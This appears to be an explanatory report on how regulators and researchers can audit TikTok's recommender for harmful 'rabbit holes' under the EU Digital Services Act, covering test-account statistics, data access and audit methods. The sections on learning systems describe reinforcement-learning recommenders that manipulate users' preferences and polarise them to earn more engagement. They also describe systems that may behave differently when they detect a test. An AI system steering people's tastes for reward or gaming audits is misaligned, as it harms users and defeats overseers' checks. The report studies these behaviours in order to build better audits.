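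Amnesty International tested TikTok in 2025 with three accounts for fictional 13-year-olds in France. Its researchers scrolled by hand and watched the sad videos that came up. Within 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video in all three feeds was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressing. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes. Dittmer (2026) cites this research in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* to argue for binding design rules. She adds that TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings, pointing to its content rules and user tools.

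Three accounts are enough to show that the feed can do this, but not how often it does. Even if only 37% of accounts that behaved this way ended up with such a feed, all three accounts in a test would do so about 5% of the time. The accounts also followed a deliberate pattern, and a teenager who watches some sad videos and skips others may get a different feed. The result therefore applies to persistent viewers rather than typical ones. It is still relevant to a rule meant to protect vulnerable teenagers, since they may be the persistent viewers.

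A language model could make test accounts behave more naturally. A simple script might identify dieting videos by their hashtags and miss those without any. A model could instead use the caption, transcript and a few frames to estimate how long a 15-year-old worried about her weight would keep watching. The tester could then create hundreds of fictional users with little extra work. But the model's estimates may reflect a stereotype of such teenagers, and they may change when its developer updates it. Testers can check for stereotyping by comparing the estimated viewing times with those of real teenagers.

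Using the same model to choose what to watch and to label the results is also unwise. If it misclassifies gym routines as dieting videos, it will watch the gym routines, receive more of them, and count them as evidence of a rabbit hole. Labels from people, or at least from a different model, would help expose the error.

### How much twenty accounts can reveal

Reports of such tests often stress the number of videos, which can make the results look more precise than they are. Suppose 20 accounts record 200 videos each, and 30% of the 4,000 videos are about dieting. If each video were an independent observation, the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary if the tester repeated the study, would be

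√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 4,000) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

But the videos are not independent, because the recommender picks an account's next video partly from how that account reacted to the last. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if two videos from the same account are no more alike than two from different accounts, and 1 if each account sees only one kind. With m videos per account and n in total, the sample carries about as much information as

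n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent videos. Even a correlation of 0.05 makes a large difference. The 4,000 videos are then worth 4,000 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.05), or about 365, and the standard error rises to 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25% to 35%, instead of 29% to 31%.

Recording more videos from the same accounts hardly helps, as this table shows for the same correlation and a measured share of 30%.

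| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Equivalent independent videos | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 365 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 382 | 2.3 points |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 731 | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 2,051 | 1.0 point |

The last design is the most precise for its size, but 20 videos may be too few for a feed to narrow. Testing for rabbit holes requires both long sessions and many accounts, which makes the study expensive.

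The error matters most when a tester compares two results. Suppose a platform introduces a safeguard, and a second test with 20 new accounts finds 25% dieting videos instead of 30%. A tester who treats the videos as independent will calculate a difference of five standard errors and conclude that the safeguard worked. With the correlation included, the difference is only 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

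The correlation is also likely to exceed 0.05 in the feeds that worry regulators most. If some accounts fall into a rabbit hole and others do not, videos within an account will be very similar. At a correlation of 0.3, the 4,000 videos give only as much precision as 66 independent ones, and the standard error is 5.6 points. In the extreme case, six of the 20 accounts receive only dieting videos and the other 14 receive none. The average is still 30%, but a tester who reported only that figure would leave out the most important result, which is the split between accounts. For a rule about repetition, the tester should report each account's share and its longest run of similar videos.

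### Histories donated by users

Test accounts show how the recommender responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour. To learn how it responds to real people, researchers can ask them to donate their data. EU data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and TikTok lets users download a file that includes their viewing history. Volunteers can remove their messages from the file and send the rest to a researcher. Other volunteers install software that records their feed, as participants did in the political experiments on X and Facebook.

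A viewing history donated by a user can cover months, so it can show how long a feed stayed narrow. But it may not distinguish videos the recommender picked from those the user searched for, so researchers cannot easily separate the recommender's influence from the user's own taste. A test with controlled accounts can separate the two.

Volunteers may also differ from other users. Suppose 5% of teenagers have feeds dominated by dieting videos, and these teenagers are half as likely as others to donate their history, perhaps out of embarrassment. Only about 2.6% of the donated histories will show the problem. Collecting ten times as many histories would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. Younger teenagers may also need a parent's consent, and the parents who agree may be those who already supervise their children's phones.

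Data donation and test accounts work better together. Donated histories can show how long real teenagers watch different kinds of video, and testers can give their accounts the same viewing habits. If the test accounts still get much narrower feeds than the volunteers did, either the accounts are unrealistic or the volunteers are unrepresentative, and researchers can investigate which.

### The Commission's case against TikTok's feed

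On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published its preliminary findings on rabbit holes in TikTok's "For You" feed. The more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, the Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services*. The Commission considers this harmful when the repeated content is about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Possible effects include anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsening of existing eating disorders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026).

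The Commission criticized TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release. The Commission says TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended". Pressing "not interested" may not be enough either, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to the user's choice to see less of something.

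A button could lose its effect in this way if the recommender subtracted five points from a theme when the user pressed "not interested" and added one point whenever the user watched a video on that theme to the end. Watching five more such videos to the end, even reluctantly, would cancel one press. A similar button worked well on YouTube's homepage in the test described earlier, but testers need to keep watching after they press the button to find out whether the effect lasts.

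According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They found that TikTok's dispersion techniques were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that "not interested" stopped working after a while.

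The investigators chose videos that were legal and did not break TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos and those in the "SkinnyTok" trend. Removing banned content would not solve this problem, as TikTok's staff had found when they reviewed the feed of the 16-year-old who died. The Commission's choice also avoids some arguments about free expression, since the Commission is not asking TikTok to take any of the videos down.

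The precision of the results can't be judged from the total of 20,000 videos alone. If 100 test accounts had each recorded 200 videos, with a correlation of 0.05 between videos from the same account, the sample would be about as precise as 1,800 independent videos. If 20 accounts had each recorded 1,000, it would be as precise as fewer than 400. The officials may also have collected some of the videos in other ways. Either design would detect a large effect but might miss a small improvement after TikTok changes its feed.

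TikTok's published risk assessment supports part of the Commission's criticism. Isola examined the 2025 version, in which TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing can harm people even when each video is allowed. TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. These ratings cover a whole category, including dangerous challenges and excessive use, so they do not isolate the recommender's contribution.

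The evidence for the lower rating is weak. TikTok relies partly on the number of videos it removed under its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that stay on the app. It measures its user controls by how many people adopt them rather than by how their feeds change. TikTok also does not state how much repetition its dispersion system allows. It writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", so it could loosen the limit without contradicting that statement.

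### The changes the Commission wants

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. These requests are much more specific than its advice in February, when it asked TikTok to adapt its recommender without explaining how. According to Martin, officials called the findings the first direct challenge by EU regulators to the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform. They also said the investigation had inspired the limit on engagement signals in the proposed KIDS Act.

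Dropping viewing time could mean two things. TikTok could stop using each person's viewing times to work out what that person likes, but still train the recommender to maximise total viewing. This would leave open the gap in the draft KIDS Act described earlier, because the recommender could still learn from other people which videos are hardest to stop watching. Alternatively, TikTok could remove viewing time from the reward as well. That would be a bigger change to its business, and outsiders would struggle to confirm it without the company's training records.

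Neither version would necessarily end rabbit holes, because someone who likes every sad video also gives the recommender a strong signal. The Commission names likes among the interactions that lead to more of the same, but it singles out viewing time as the signal to disable. TikTok might therefore also need to limit repetition directly. The Commission has not proposed a number for that limit, which leaves TikTok to decide how many similar videos are too many, at least until the Commission tests the new feed.

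TikTok rejects the findings. It says the Commission's statements "are fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*) and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. In this general reply, TikTok does not identify the alleged errors or give figures on how often the feed repeats a theme. It could still give a detailed answer, because it can now examine the Commission's file and respond in writing. Dittmer noted on 16 November that the formal response was still due.

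The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services before it decides whether to confirm the breach and fine TikTok. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, reports that the Commission described TikTok as cooperative so far and would rather solve the problem than impose a penalty. The DSA sets no deadline for ending such a case. The Commission opened its investigation more than two years before these findings, and a recommender can change many times in two years, so some of the Commission's measurements may be out of date.

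### Testing without the exact algorithm

One official told journalists that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is reasonable for the question the Commission had to answer, because the DSA requires platforms to reduce harm to users, and users experience the feed rather than the code. Meßmer and Degeling point out that a platform runs many algorithms together, and that the result also depends on what people upload and how they react. An inspector could therefore read all the code and still not know how many dieting videos a 15-year-old will see.

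Testers can learn something about how a recommender works from outside. To check whether viewing time outweighs the "not interested" button, they could have two groups of accounts press the button on ten dieting videos. One group would then watch any further dieting videos to the end, and the other would skip them. If the theme returned only in the first group, viewing time would be the likely reason.

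In the Commission's case, officials had TikTok's internal documents and data as well as external tests. The internal material may have shown them which signals the recommender uses and what the company knew about its safeguards. External tests alone cover only the situations the testers thought of, during the weeks when they ran the tests. If the company were withholding a safeguard from a tenth of its users, such tests would reveal it only if some of the test accounts happened to be in that group and the testers recognised the pattern.

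The Commission could have demanded more under the DSA. Article 40 allows it to require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Article 69 allows its inspectors to enter the company's premises and ask for explanations of its algorithms, and Article 72 allows it to order access to databases and algorithms and to bring in outside experts. A company that gives false or misleading answers to a request for information risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover. These powers make a platform's answers to the Commission more reliable than its answers to a journalist, and they could help the Commission check whether TikTok had stopped using viewing time.

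Officials said they had spent two and a half years building "amongst the world's most advanced investigatory infrastructures", and that they must keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. If TikTok knew, for example, that the Commission's accounts always watched the first three dieting videos and then pressed "not interested", it could recognise the pattern and give those accounts an unusually varied feed.

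Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests or checking whether the Commission allowed for similar videos within an account. Other platforms cannot run the same test on their own feeds and fix problems before an investigation starts. TikTok's users have to trust that the labels were sensible, for example that a video about recovering from an eating disorder was not labelled harmful. TikTok may learn much of this from the file, so the secrecy could exclude the public more than the company.

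The Commission could publish the parts of the method that are hard to exploit: its definition of each theme, the number of accounts, the error rate of the labels, and the measured shares with their margins of error. It could keep the test accounts' identities, habits and schedules secret, and change them between tests. A platform that wanted to pass would then have to reduce repetition for everyone, because it could not tell test accounts from real users.

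### Researchers' access to platform data

The platform's own records cover every user and every recommendation, so they avoid the main weaknesses of test accounts and donated histories. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two ways researchers can request data from very large platforms under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The regulator handles most of these requests because most of the large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

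Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already publicly accessible, such as posts and view counts. This data helps them study what people publish, but not what one person sees in a row. For example, a million views of dieting videos in a week could come from a million people watching one each or from 1,000 people watching 1,000 each. Only the second case is a rabbit hole, but researchers can't tell the two apart from the total.

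Researchers need non-public data to tell the two apart, and a national regulator must vet them before they can get it. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They may request only data that is necessary for, and proportionate to, a study of systemic risks in the EU or of measures against those risks, and they must publish their results free of charge. A campaigning organisation such as Amnesty would probably not qualify on its own. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request on the researcher's behalf.

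This second route became usable on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules for it took effect. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. By then, more than ten months after the rules took effect, regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data. They examine applications closely and go through several rounds of questions with the researchers before considering approval. A study that compares platforms needs a separate application for each one.

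Researchers also have to guess what data to request. The DSA rules require platforms to provide catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described these catalogues as underdeveloped and very superficial. A researcher may suspect that TikTok gives every video a "sadness" score without knowing whether the score exists or what it is called. While the rules were being drafted, researchers also asked for data on the A/B tests that platforms run all the time. Such data would be especially valuable for studying safeguards, because the platform has already created the comparison groups. Researchers could have used it to measure the effect of TikTok's dispersion experiment on people's feeds.

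Platforms argued against broad access, saying their data is highly sensitive and researchers might handle it carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data. Still, a viewing history can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a person's sexuality, so some of the caution is justified. Many studies of repetition would not need individual histories. A platform could supply a table showing how many minors saw no dieting videos in an hour, how many saw one, and so on up to the highest number. The researcher would learn how common heavy exposure is without seeing anyone's account, although the result would still depend on how the platform labels videos.

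Even access to public data has caused disputes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta, for both Facebook and Instagram, had breached this part of the DSA. It said that burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. According to Bruns's account of the talk, platforms still disagree about which data counts as public, their application procedures differ widely, and some respond poorly to researchers' questions.

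## What an audit of a learning system must examine

An auditor with access to all of a platform's records must still choose which to examine. Reinforcement learning makes this choice harder because the recommender keeps learning after the audit. Training also rewards the recommender for the effects of whole sequences of recommendations, and those effects may include changes in what users want.

### A policy that keeps changing

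Daily retraining on new records can change a policy after an audit even if nobody edits the code. At YouTube, routine retraining typically moves one of the protected measures described earlier by 0.8%. If changes of that size accumulated at random over 30 retrainings, the measure would typically drift by 0.8 × √30, or about 4.4%, even though no single change would look unusual.

A recommender can also learn from events unrelated to its design. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign on a platform. The campaign was part of a content moderation effort meant to promote social good. It changed what users did, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour. The recommender then gave different categories more space in the feed, and engagement stayed changed after the campaign ended. The researchers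 advise platforms to judge such measures by their long-term effects on the whole system. For a prompt that discourages dieting videos, this would mean comparing feeds with and without the prompt again some months later.

An audit has to cover the training process as well as one trained model, and the auditor has to repeat the measurements on a schedule and after major changes.

### Acceptable videos in a harmful order

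An auditor who checks videos one at a time will miss harmful repetition like that in the feed TikTok's staff reviewed. The share of videos on a theme can also mislead, because it doesn't show the order in which they appear. Suppose dieting videos make up 10% of each of two feeds. In one, every video has a 10% chance of being about dieting, whatever came before it, so runs of dieting videos average 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 1.1 videos. In the other, a dieting video is followed by another 90% of the time, so runs average 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 videos.

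Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, base an audit on the probabilities of moving from one kind of item to another. The platform supplies anonymous data on the feeds people saw and on reference feeds produced without regard to its financial interests. The auditor then tests whether the probabilities differ too much between the two sets of feeds. The model assumes that, within each period, the next item depends only on the current one, which does not hold for a feed that narrows gradually over 150 videos.

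### Changing what users want

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for example because the platform has more videos to suit them. A recommender that maximises total engagement can increase it by moving users towards the tastes that are easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal diagram to trace a recommender's incentive to change users' opinions. A recommendation affects whether the user clicks, and clicks produce reward, as the designers intend. But a recommendation can also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks and so later reward. If changing opinions raises total reward, a learning algorithm can learn to do it without being programmed to. They define a recommender as exploiting this opportunity if, in at least one situation, it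 recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

The researchers' simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. One of the five simulated users initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The researchers also built in a polarising effect, loosely modelled on studies of real users. Each post from the opposing side raises a left-wing or right-wing user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, to a maximum of 75%.

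Without that effect, the recommender would get the most clicks from this user by showing only left-wing posts, for an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If each right-wing post instead raises the 40% figure by a fifth, up to a maximum of 75%, four of them are enough to reach the maximum. Showing four right-wing posts and then 26 left-wing posts therefore yields an expected 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75, or about 20 clicks.

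A standard algorithm, Q-learning, learned this kind of strategy for four of the five users. It first tested their tastes, then showed mostly posts from the opposing side, and in the second half showed posts from their own side. The centrist's preferences did not respond to recommendations, and the algorithm catered to them. It also used the strategy on four users who were not in its training. A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, so a platform in this simulation would have lost little by avoiding deliberate polarisation.

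The simulation shows that an algorithm can find such an effect if one exists. It does not show whether real users respond strongly enough, and most of the political experiments described earlier found little or no effect on opinions. But viewing habits may be easier to change than opinions, and a video app is rewarded for viewing.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to measure and limit the changes a recommender causes in users' preferences. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to see. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more reward from them.

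The researchers gave each recommender three scores, for how well users' choices matched their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences users develop when recommendations are random. The last is a rough stand-in for "natural" change. One version of the recommender received all three scores, weighted equally, as its reward.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Total |
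|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the short-sighted recommender, but users ended up choosing things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less, so a ban on long-term planning would not fully solve the problem. Adding the other two scores largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

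The researchers deliberately chose a setting that would reward manipulation, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about real platforms. Early tastes may also be the wrong standard. Someone who discovers jazz through a music app has changed preferences and may be glad of the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar objection to rewarding a recommender according to an old model of the user, because the recommender would keep withholding political content from someone who had since become interested in it.

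### Evidence from deployed recommenders

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Gauthier and colleagues have since shown that X's live feed can influence political opinions, but the algorithm may have promoted conservative posts simply because people reacted to them. The experiment did not test whether the system had learned to change opinions to earn more engagement later.

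The campaign experiment shows another part of the process, in which a live recommender picks up a change in behaviour and makes it last, although the campaign started that change.

A platform could test for tampering more directly. It would use the same data to train one recommender on immediate engagement and another on long-term engagement, then assign users to them at random. The warning sign would be recommendations that lower engagement at first, followed by a change in users' tastes that raises it. To check whether tastes had changed, the platform could later give both groups the same varied set of videos and compare their choices.

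### Counterfactual tests

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes one thing in the data and checks how the recommendations change. Auditors outside the company can approximate this with test accounts. An auditor who can query the model can do it exactly, by copying a teenager's record, deleting the dieting videos from the copy's viewing history, and giving both versions to the same frozen model. Since the policy picks videos partly at random, the auditor has to repeat the comparison many times. If dieting videos fall from 30% of recommendations to 5%, the model was recommending most of them because of the dieting videos in the teenager's history.

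The auditor can also change other people's data. Akpinar and colleagues propose a measure called stability, the largest change in one person's recommendations when a limited number of other users' data changes. Low stability could mean that a small coordinated group can influence what everyone sees. The same approach could help with the gap in the draft KIDS Act described earlier. An auditor could retrain a copy of the recommender without adults' viewing times and see whether minors' feeds changed. Retraining would be expensive on a large platform. The method also covers only the next recommendation, so finding a rabbit hole would require further assumptions about how the user reacts to each video.

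*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. The test applies to any rule of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two users", such as a rule that medical articles should not depend on a reader's politics. The auditor invents pairs of users who differ only in the relevant trait, obtains a feed for each user, and summarises each feed with a statistical model. The platform fails if the two summaries differ by more than chance would explain.

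In the simplest case, the auditor gives each article a score between −1 (against vaccination) and 1 (in favour). With *m* articles per feed, averages *a* and *b*, a known standard deviation σ and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the platform fails if

(a − b)² ÷ σ² ≥ 2 × 3.84 ÷ m

For 50 articles, the right-hand side is 0.154. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.36 and the platform fails. If the standard deviation is 0.8 instead, the left-hand side is 0.14 and the platform passes, even though the gap between the averages is the same.

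The platform can therefore pass by making both feeds more varied. Cen and Shah welcome this because it gives platforms a reason to add diversity, and they prove that under certain conditions the added diversity does not reduce the platform's reward. A health regulator might disagree, because here the added content could be articles against vaccination.

Cen and Shah's guarantee concerns users' decisions. They model a "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed as closely as possible. If even this user's decisions would not reveal which of two feeds they had seen, nobody else's would. The proof is exact only for very long feeds, and it treats the items in a feed as independent draws, which is a poor assumption when a feed repeats a theme. The paper contains no experiments. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate,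 a platform that complies fully has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent comparisons, so the auditor should allow for a few failures, an option Cen and Shah provide.

Huleihel and Refael object that auditors would have to repeat the test endlessly, and that an uncooperative platform could comply only while being tested. They also think that assuming the most gullible user may be unrealistic and cause too many alarms, so they average the influence over many users. This seems the wrong choice for protecting vulnerable teenagers, because an average can hide the influence on them, as it can under a platform-wide cap. Cen and Shah test individual pairs for that reason.

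*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes a later version of the idea. It would compare each person's feed with a baseline for the same person, such as a chronological list of posts from accounts they follow, rather than comparing users with each other. Lawmakers would not have to define acceptable content, which suits American free-speech law. But people who follow conspiracy theorists would still get conspiracy theories, as the paper acknowledges, and a teenager who follows dieting accounts would get dieting videos. The algorithm may also have shaped the baseline by influencing whom people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

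### Showing users someone else's recommendations

Different feeds may simply reflect different tastes. *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues) suggests checking whether any user would be better off with another user's recommendations. If a woman would prefer the job advertisements the system shows to men, she "envies" them, and the recommender is treating her unfairly. A recommender is envy-free if no user prefers another's recommendations by more than a margin ε.

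An auditor cannot learn this from existing records, because the woman has never seen the other advertisements. The audit therefore experiments on her feed:

1. The auditor picks other users at random, whose policies will be compared with hers.
2. At each step, she gets either a normal recommendation or one that another user's policy would make in the same situation.
3. The auditor records the reward, such as a click, and updates a range of plausible values for each policy.
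4. The auditor drops any policy that is clearly no more than ε better than her own.
5. The audit ends when some policy is clearly better than hers, which proves envy, or when none are left.

This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player has to find out which machine pays best by trying them. Experimenting can worsen the user's feed, so Do and colleagues set a limit. After any number of steps *t*, the policies used so far must satisfy

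(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₜ) ÷ t ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀

Here μ₀ is the expected reward from a normal recommendation, and μ₁ to μₜ are the expected rewards of the policies used at each step. Suppose a user likes 50% of normal recommendations and 30% of experimental ones taken from other people's recommendations, and α is 10%. The average must stay at or above 45%, so at most a quarter of recommendations can be experimental. Whenever another experiment might break the limit, the algorithm shows a normal recommendation. The algorithm stays within the limit with a probability the auditor chooses, such as 95%.

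Testing everyone against everyone would take too long on a large platform, so the researchers also offer a weaker certificate that at least 90% of users would clearly prefer the recommendations of no more than 10% of other users. Certifying this with 95% confidence requires testing only 41 users, each against 75 other policies, however large the platform is.

In simulations with music and film data, a very strict limit made the audit longer, but a moderate limit sometimes shortened it because the extra normal recommendations gave a more precise benchmark. Where envy existed, the experiments improved users' recommendations on average. The method assumes that policies and tastes stay fixed during the audit, which may be reasonable over days but less so over months.

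Whether the audit suits safety rules depends on how it measures reward. If reward is viewing time, a teenager with an eating disorder may "envy" someone whose feed is full of dieting videos, and the audit would count the platform's protection as unfair. The audit's limit also protects only average reward, so it would not stop the audit from showing her those videos. An auditor would have to exclude such material first and use a better measure of value, such as survey ratings. Do and colleagues also warn that the auditor must address research ethics and privacy, since one person's recommendations can reveal information about them to another.

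### Estimating an untried policy from logs

An auditor can estimate a new policy's effects before anyone uses it by applying the correction described earlier, which weights each logged choice by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy picks dieting videos 10% of the time and the new one would pick them 30% of the time. Each dieting record then counts 3 times, and every other record counts 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78 times. If users press "not interested" on 6% of dieting videos and 1% of others, the overall rate is 1.5% under the old policy and an estimated 2.5% under the new one.

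The method breaks down for long sequences because the weights multiply. If each choice is independent, ten dieting videos in a row have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The old policy would produce such a run in only one of every 10 billion ten-video sequences, so the log would probably contain no examples of the harm the auditor is looking for.

Carroll and colleagues instead train a model of users on the logs. The model learns to estimate people's preferences and predict their next choice from the lists they saw and what they chose. The auditor lets the new policy recommend a list, has the model predict the choice and the resulting preferences, adds both to the simulated history, and repeats. The researchers trained their model on 7,500 sequences of ten steps each. They could check its estimates because their users were simulated.

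The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one, ordinary reinforcement learning, giving it a total of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. It underestimated the version with all three scores, giving it 14.87 instead of 16.05. Such a model could help an auditor decide which of two policies needs closer scrutiny, but using it to certify that a policy stays within a legal limit would be risky. Real users are more complicated, and the model's predictions about situations missing from the logs are largely guesswork.

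### The records an auditor needs

These methods suggest a list of records that a platform should keep.

| Record | What it should contain | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Every signal, its weight and the time horizon | Viewing time is gone from the main score but survives in a model that supplies the reward |
| Constraints | The definition of each theme, the limit, the period and the classifier's error rate | A cap of three videos an hour has quietly become five, or misses a new dieting trend |
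| Results per user | The spread of exposure and the longest runs, as well as averages | A low average hides some feeds full of one theme |
| Recommendations in order | The time, the user's response and the probability of each choice | Acceptable videos form a harmful sequence |
| Experiments and holdout groups | Who lacked which safeguard, for how long, and what the company measured | Some users never received a protection the company had announced, as at TikTok |
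| Long-term comparisons | The tastes and feeds of randomly assigned groups, months apart | Engagement rises because the recommender has changed what people want |
| Changes | The date, reason and measured effect of each edit and retraining | The system complied on the day of the audit and stopped the following week |

The change log should include versions that the company tested and rejected. The company also needs to save the probabilities when it makes each recommendation, because engineers may be unable to reconstruct them after the model changes.

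Keeping every user's full history for years would create a serious privacy risk. A platform could instead keep full histories for a random sample of users, identified by code rather than name, and only summary counts for everyone else. The sample would have to be large enough to include rare cases. If one user in 1,000 has a feed dominated by dieting videos, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 100,000 would include about 100.

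A system might behave differently when it can detect a test, so unannounced checks and logs of real traffic help. The auditor can also use test accounts to check the logs. If an account received six dieting videos in an hour and the platform's log shows three, either the labels or the log must be wrong.

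## Whether audits should be compulsory

A platform could keep all of these records and still refuse to show them to anyone. Whether the law should force it to disclose them is separate from whether the state may decide how varied a feed must be. A legislature could make TikTok prove that it spreads similar videos apart, as it says it does, without specifying how far apart they should be. It could also require a minimum level of variety but not assign anyone to check it.

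### Why platforms should have to prove it

Supporters of compulsory audits point out that companies can profit from weak constraints. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group that supported California in the lawsuits over its law on children's feeds, says leaks showed that technology companies knew their engagement-maximising features were profitable but bad for users. EPIC has taken a side in the debate, but the internal TikTok documents described earlier support its claim.

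Suppose that ignoring a cap on repetition raises a platform's annual turnover by 0.3%, and that the fine for being caught is 6% of turnover, the maximum under the DSA. Ignoring the cap then pays unless the chance of being caught in a given year is above 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5%. If the likely fine is only 1%, the chance has to be above 30%. Without access to a company's records, outsiders may not catch violations nearly that often. For example, the public learned of TikTok's holdout group more than four years after the test began.

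Users cannot check compliance themselves. A teenager who sees five dieting videos in an hour cannot tell whether the platform has no cap on such videos, a cap of five, or a cap of three that failed, or whether it has put her in a control group.

Voluntary disclosure has not been enough. Twitter released only part of its code, and TikTok has been silent about its holdout group. But compulsory disclosure has been patchy too, since the DSA risk assessments that Liberties and EPD examined contained no measures of variety. The case for giving outsiders access to evidence is therefore stronger than the case for making companies publish longer reports.

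### Four objections and their replies

Audits have fixed costs, which are a heavier burden for small firms. If an audit costs €5 million, a company with a turnover of €100 billion spends 0.005% of it, while one with a turnover of €50 million spends 10%. The DSA addresses this by requiring audits only of the services with the most users. But user numbers are an imperfect guide to wealth, since the list includes Wikipedia, which is run by a charity.

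Audits also take less work than some other forms of accountability. A 2021 Texas law would have required platforms to explain individual post removals. In one quarter of that year, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech and almost 9 million of bullying, according to the US Supreme Court (2024) in *Moody v. NetChoice*. By checking a random sample of 1,000 removals, an auditor could estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. This comparison rests on arithmetic, however, and a full audit of a recommender would need far more than one sample.

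Trade secrets are a more serious concern when an auditor needs to see the reward and its weights, because a competitor could copy them and a spammer could exploit them. The usual reply is that a company can show them to an auditor without publishing them. Commission officials also tested TikTok's feed without relying on the exact algorithm, which suggests that many checks don't need the secrets. But that evidence only covers rules about what users see. An auditor will need the training records to confirm that viewing time is no longer part of the reward.

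Critics who want tougher enforcement worry that weak audits create false assurance. Albert fears that DSA audits could become "just another routinised compliance product", and notes that the UK regulator fined BDO, X's new auditor, £6.5 million for faking audit evidence in unrelated work. A careless auditor's clean opinion may be worse than no opinion if it leads a regulator to scrutinise the platform less.

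The best reply is to change who hires the auditor, and there is good evidence for this from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In a two-year field experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

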